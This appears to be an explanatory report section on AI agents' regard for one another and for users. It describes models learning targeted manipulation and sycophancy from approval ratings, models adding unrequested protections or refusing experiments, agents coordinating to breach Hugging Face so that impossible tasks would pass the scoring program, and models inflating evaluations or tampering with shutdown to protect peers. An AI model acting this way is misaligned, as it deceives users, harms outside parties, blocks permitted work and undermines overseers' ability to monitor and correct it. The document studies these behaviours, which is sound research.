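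Later studies with stronger models support the findings about the selfish reward more clearly than those about the moral rewards. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found that ordinary reinforcement learning made initially cooperative language models opportunistic in social dilemmas. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) cites two studies of models without such training. In one, *CoopEval* (2026), leading models defected by default unless the game included a mechanism such as a contract. In the other, a simulation of agents competing for scarce resources, Claude models mostly shared, while GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials. These studies don't test moral rewards, so they don't show whether a larger model would learn the principle rather than the habit Gemma seems to have learned.

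### Approval as a stand-in for benefit

The utilitarian reward requires a table of payoffs, which a conversation with a person doesn't have. Developers of chat assistants instead rely heavily on approval. People rate or compare answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. A model can raise this proxy reward through *sycophancy*, pleasing users with flattery or agreement at the expense of accurate or useful advice.

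For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in everyday situations, including therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this brought better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and manipulate only them.

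Manipulation that targets only susceptible users is hard to notice, as a made-up example shows. Suppose honest advice gets approval from 60% of users, whether or not they are susceptible, while manipulative advice gets approval from 90% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that manipulates everyone gets 21.4% approval. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users gets 60.6%, which is higher than the 60% for honest advice, but a developer watching the average would probably miss the difference.

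Further safety training and automatic filtering of bad answers reduced the problem in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often this happens with real people.

A milder case involved real users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, but withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users too much. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because automatic tests had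 looked good and users in a trial had liked it.

The problem shrank after that but did not disappear. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Later that year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

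Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a model. Those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. Their ratings did not account for the interests of the other person in the conflict. Companies have since replaced many of the models tested, so the 50% figure may not describe current ones. But training a new model on such ratings will still reward flattery, because people preferred the flattering answers.

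### Comfort and help for other models

Language models also help other AI agents, sometimes when no user has asked them to. Cassel and colleagues tested for *welfare regard*, which they define as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. This is close to an altruistic motive in the terms used for the gridworlds. The definition covers anything that might have welfare, and Cassel and colleagues leave open whether AI models do.

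The experiments tested five models, each as both helper and recipient: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table describes the four main settings.

| Helper's role | Situation | What counted as regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A reviewer insults an agent working for the helper | Comforting the agent or reporting the reviewer |
| Coworker | The helper's jobs fill a shared queue, so another agent can't run its own | Giving up places in the queue |
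| Peer | Another agent says it is struggling with a proof | Comforting it or offering help |
| Researcher | A user requests an experiment that might harm the model under study | Raising concerns, refusing or adding protections |

Two further settings were also coworker tasks, and in a third the helper monitored other agents' conversations. On average across the seven settings, Claude's behaviour met the researchers' criteria 38% of the time, compared with 27% to 32% for the other models.

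These averages depend heavily on the choice of settings. Grok came second to last overall but gave up the most places in the queue. Gemini offered practical help to a struggling peer in 29% of sessions, more than any other model, but showed almost no regard when acting as a researcher. Claude, Gemini and GPT together comforted an insulted subordinate in 43% of sessions and a struggling peer in only 14%. The researchers belong to Anthropic, which makes Claude, or to its fellowship programme, so it would be useful to test the ranking in settings that others choose.

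The measures also combine acts that require very different sacrifices. Sending a kind message takes a few words, while giving up a place in the queue delays the helper's own work. Claude was more generous with comfort than with practical help, and GPT was the reverse. Comforting others is only weak evidence of how much a model would give up for them.

When acting as researchers, the models often added protections that nobody had requested. In experiments that gave the studied model an impossible task, Claude included a way for it to leave in 29% of cases, GPT in 18% and Gemini in 2%. The models added some protection in only 3% of cases when the experiment measured cheating, but in 43% when the user was just curious to watch a model spiral. They may have been weighing the model's treatment against the value of the research, but the wording of the request also mattered, as protections were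 more common when the user described the work as research on AI welfare.

### Cost, distress and family

Cassel and colleagues then varied the circumstances for Claude. In one test, Claude could intervene when one agent used harsh language towards another, but doing so would leave a stated number of other conversations unreviewed. It always intervened when the number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. This looks like an altruism weight that responds to how much must be given up, but the conversations left unreviewed were other agents'. The test therefore measures how Claude divides its attention between recipients, not what it would sacrifice itself. The pattern also appeared in only three of the six conversations tested, as the number made no difference in the others.

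Expressed distress had a sharper effect. Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer, whose message came in five versions. When the peer expressed no distress or moderate distress, Claude stayed with its own task. When the peer wrote that it had been stuck for hours and felt it was failing, Claude nearly always helped. When acting as a researcher, Claude expressed more concern for larger models. Across 66 models, the rank correlation between concern and size was 0.86, and adding the models' measured ability did not improve predictions of concern.

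Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models of their own family, while Grok showed less for other Groks. When the researchers changed the names in a resource-sharing task, the label clearly affected Claude's choices, but the actual model had no clear effect. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude in 51% of cases, but to Claude labelled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%.

Claude's stated reasons rarely mentioned the label. When the recipient appeared to be another Claude, Claude usually justified sharing as efficient. When the recipient was from another model family and the situation was otherwise identical, Claude usually said it had to focus on its own task. A model's explanation of why it helped is therefore weak evidence of its motive, even when the explanation sounds sincere.

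### Why the regard is only apparent

Cassel and colleagues claim only *apparent* welfare regard, because they did not establish that concern for the recipient caused the behaviour. A model that comforts an insulted agent may be following human manners. A model that shares resources may be extending its training to be helpful, or may assume that both agents have the same goal. A model that adds protections to an experiment may be avoiding anything that resembles harm, whether or not it thinks the model being studied can suffer.

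The test of distress has the same limitation. Sanyal could cut the channel through which his agent learned of its partner's need, but Cassel and colleagues changed only the words of the message. The result could therefore mean that the model cares how its peer is doing, or that it has learned to respond to distressed language. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to tell Claude that a program had inserted the distressed sentences at random, and see whether it still abandoned its task.

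Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. They mentioned such a suspicion in less than 1% of transcripts, but they may have had it in others. Even if a model is trying to benefit another, the researchers had to assume that what is good for people, such as kindness and finishing a task, is good for models too.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

A much larger case of agents helping one another occurred outside research on altruism. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents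 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could get it to pass them anyway. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

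Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but might help the rest. Other agents recruited them, seeking out especially those with little time left. When one recruit tried to postpone its experiment, another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The recruit appears to have gone ahead. Another recruit had plenty of time left and hesitated, but agreed after others urged it on. The agent that had proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it but withdrew after deciding that the risk to its own task was too high.

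By the usual definitions this is altruistic behaviour, at least towards the other agents, but the sacrifices may have been small, since several volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and can give up that chance to run an experiment that would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. The agent loses 0.02 expected passes and the others gain 1 in total. The experiment is justified if the agent values each of the others' success more than 2% as much as its own.

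Helping others was also a minority motive for joining the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning, allowing several per agent. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, both of which could help an agent with its own task. It labelled 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or return favours. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The labels also concern only the decision to join the attack, and the agents that risked their own tasks may have had different reasons for doing so. The labelling relied on what agents wrote, and Claude's unspoken preference for its own family gives us reason to distrust such accounts.

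### Pressure, imitation or training?

Obedience may explain some of what the agents did, since language models learn to follow instructions and the agents received many from one another. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI listed agents adopting one another's goals among the main causes. When the attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined it. One wrote that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." But agents also shared discoveries that nobody had asked for and that didn't help with their own tasks, which obedience can't explain.

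Imitation of human text could explain this unprompted generosity. People write about teams, comrades and heroic sacrifices, and the agents used similar language, describing some of their own acts as altruistic. An agent among hundreds of others with the same problem might continue the story as a person would. But people also often write about deserters and cheats, so imitation alone doesn't explain why the agents copied the loyal characters.

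Training for shared goals could explain this behaviour. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents were already leaving notes for one another during training runs in May. If those notes helped agents earn reward, training would have reinforced sharing them. This is the most familiar explanation from the gridworlds, where agents that share a reward learn to help one another. But the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence for this explanation is one researcher's remark and a plausible mechanism.

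Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have regarded the whole group as themselves, because about 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model. An agent that identified with all the copies would have no reason to see its own failure as a sacrifice, so its behaviour would be closer to self-interest than altruism.

These explanations can all be partly true. A model might get the idea of sacrifice from human text, training might make it more likely to act on that idea, and a request from a peer might prompt it to do so. Experiments could still show how much each contributes.

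| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance under pressure | Give agents the same information with and without requests from peers | Sacrifices become rare without requests |
| Imitation of human text | Test the model before reinforcement learning | It already makes sacrifices at a similar rate |
| Training for shared goals | Train matched copies on individual or shared rewards | Sacrifices are more common after shared rewards |
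| A wider sense of self | Describe the same peers as copies or as strangers | Agents make sacrifices mainly for copies |

Each experiment would also need to vary whether the agent could still gain from the group's success. Otherwise, an apparent sacrifice might be a way of advancing its own task. The second comparison is especially difficult because, before reinforcement learning, a model may not be capable enough to understand what it would be giving up. Researchers could instead describe a simple choice to the model in words, but its answer may differ from what it does after days of work. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests because they had no access to the internal model.

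### When helping agents harms people

Which explanation was correct made little difference to the people at Hugging Face. They were in the same position as the bystander in the blocked hallway, because the agents worked for one another and gave little weight to anyone else. Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but such concerns rarely stopped them. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email an outsider because it considered this manipulative. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

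Agents can also help one another against people when one oversees another. Developers often use one model to check another's work, and this fails if the checker protects the model it is checking. Cassel and colleagues cite *Peer Preservation* (2026), in which all eight leading models tested acted to prevent another model's shutdown, using methods that included inflating its evaluation and tampering with the shutdown mechanism. A preference for models of the same family could make this worse, because a company may well use one copy of a model to monitor another.

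Making agents indifferent to one another would not be safe either. Cassel and colleagues point out that failures to cooperate can also cause harm, for instance when each agent leaves a problem to another. In their experiments, models that seemed to care about a model being studied voiced concerns or openly added protections, and the researchers saw no covert sabotage. They also say that nobody has yet shown a link between concern for other models' welfare and collusion in current models.

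An experiment on that link would have to put the interests of agents and people in direct conflict. In Cassel and colleagues' settings, a model that helped another mostly gave up its own progress or departed from a user's instructions. In a new experiment, a monitor could discover that a peer had concealed a mistake. Reporting the mistake would lead to the peer's shutdown, while staying silent would lose a customer money. By varying the customer's loss, researchers could estimate how much harm to a person the monitor would accept to protect another agent.
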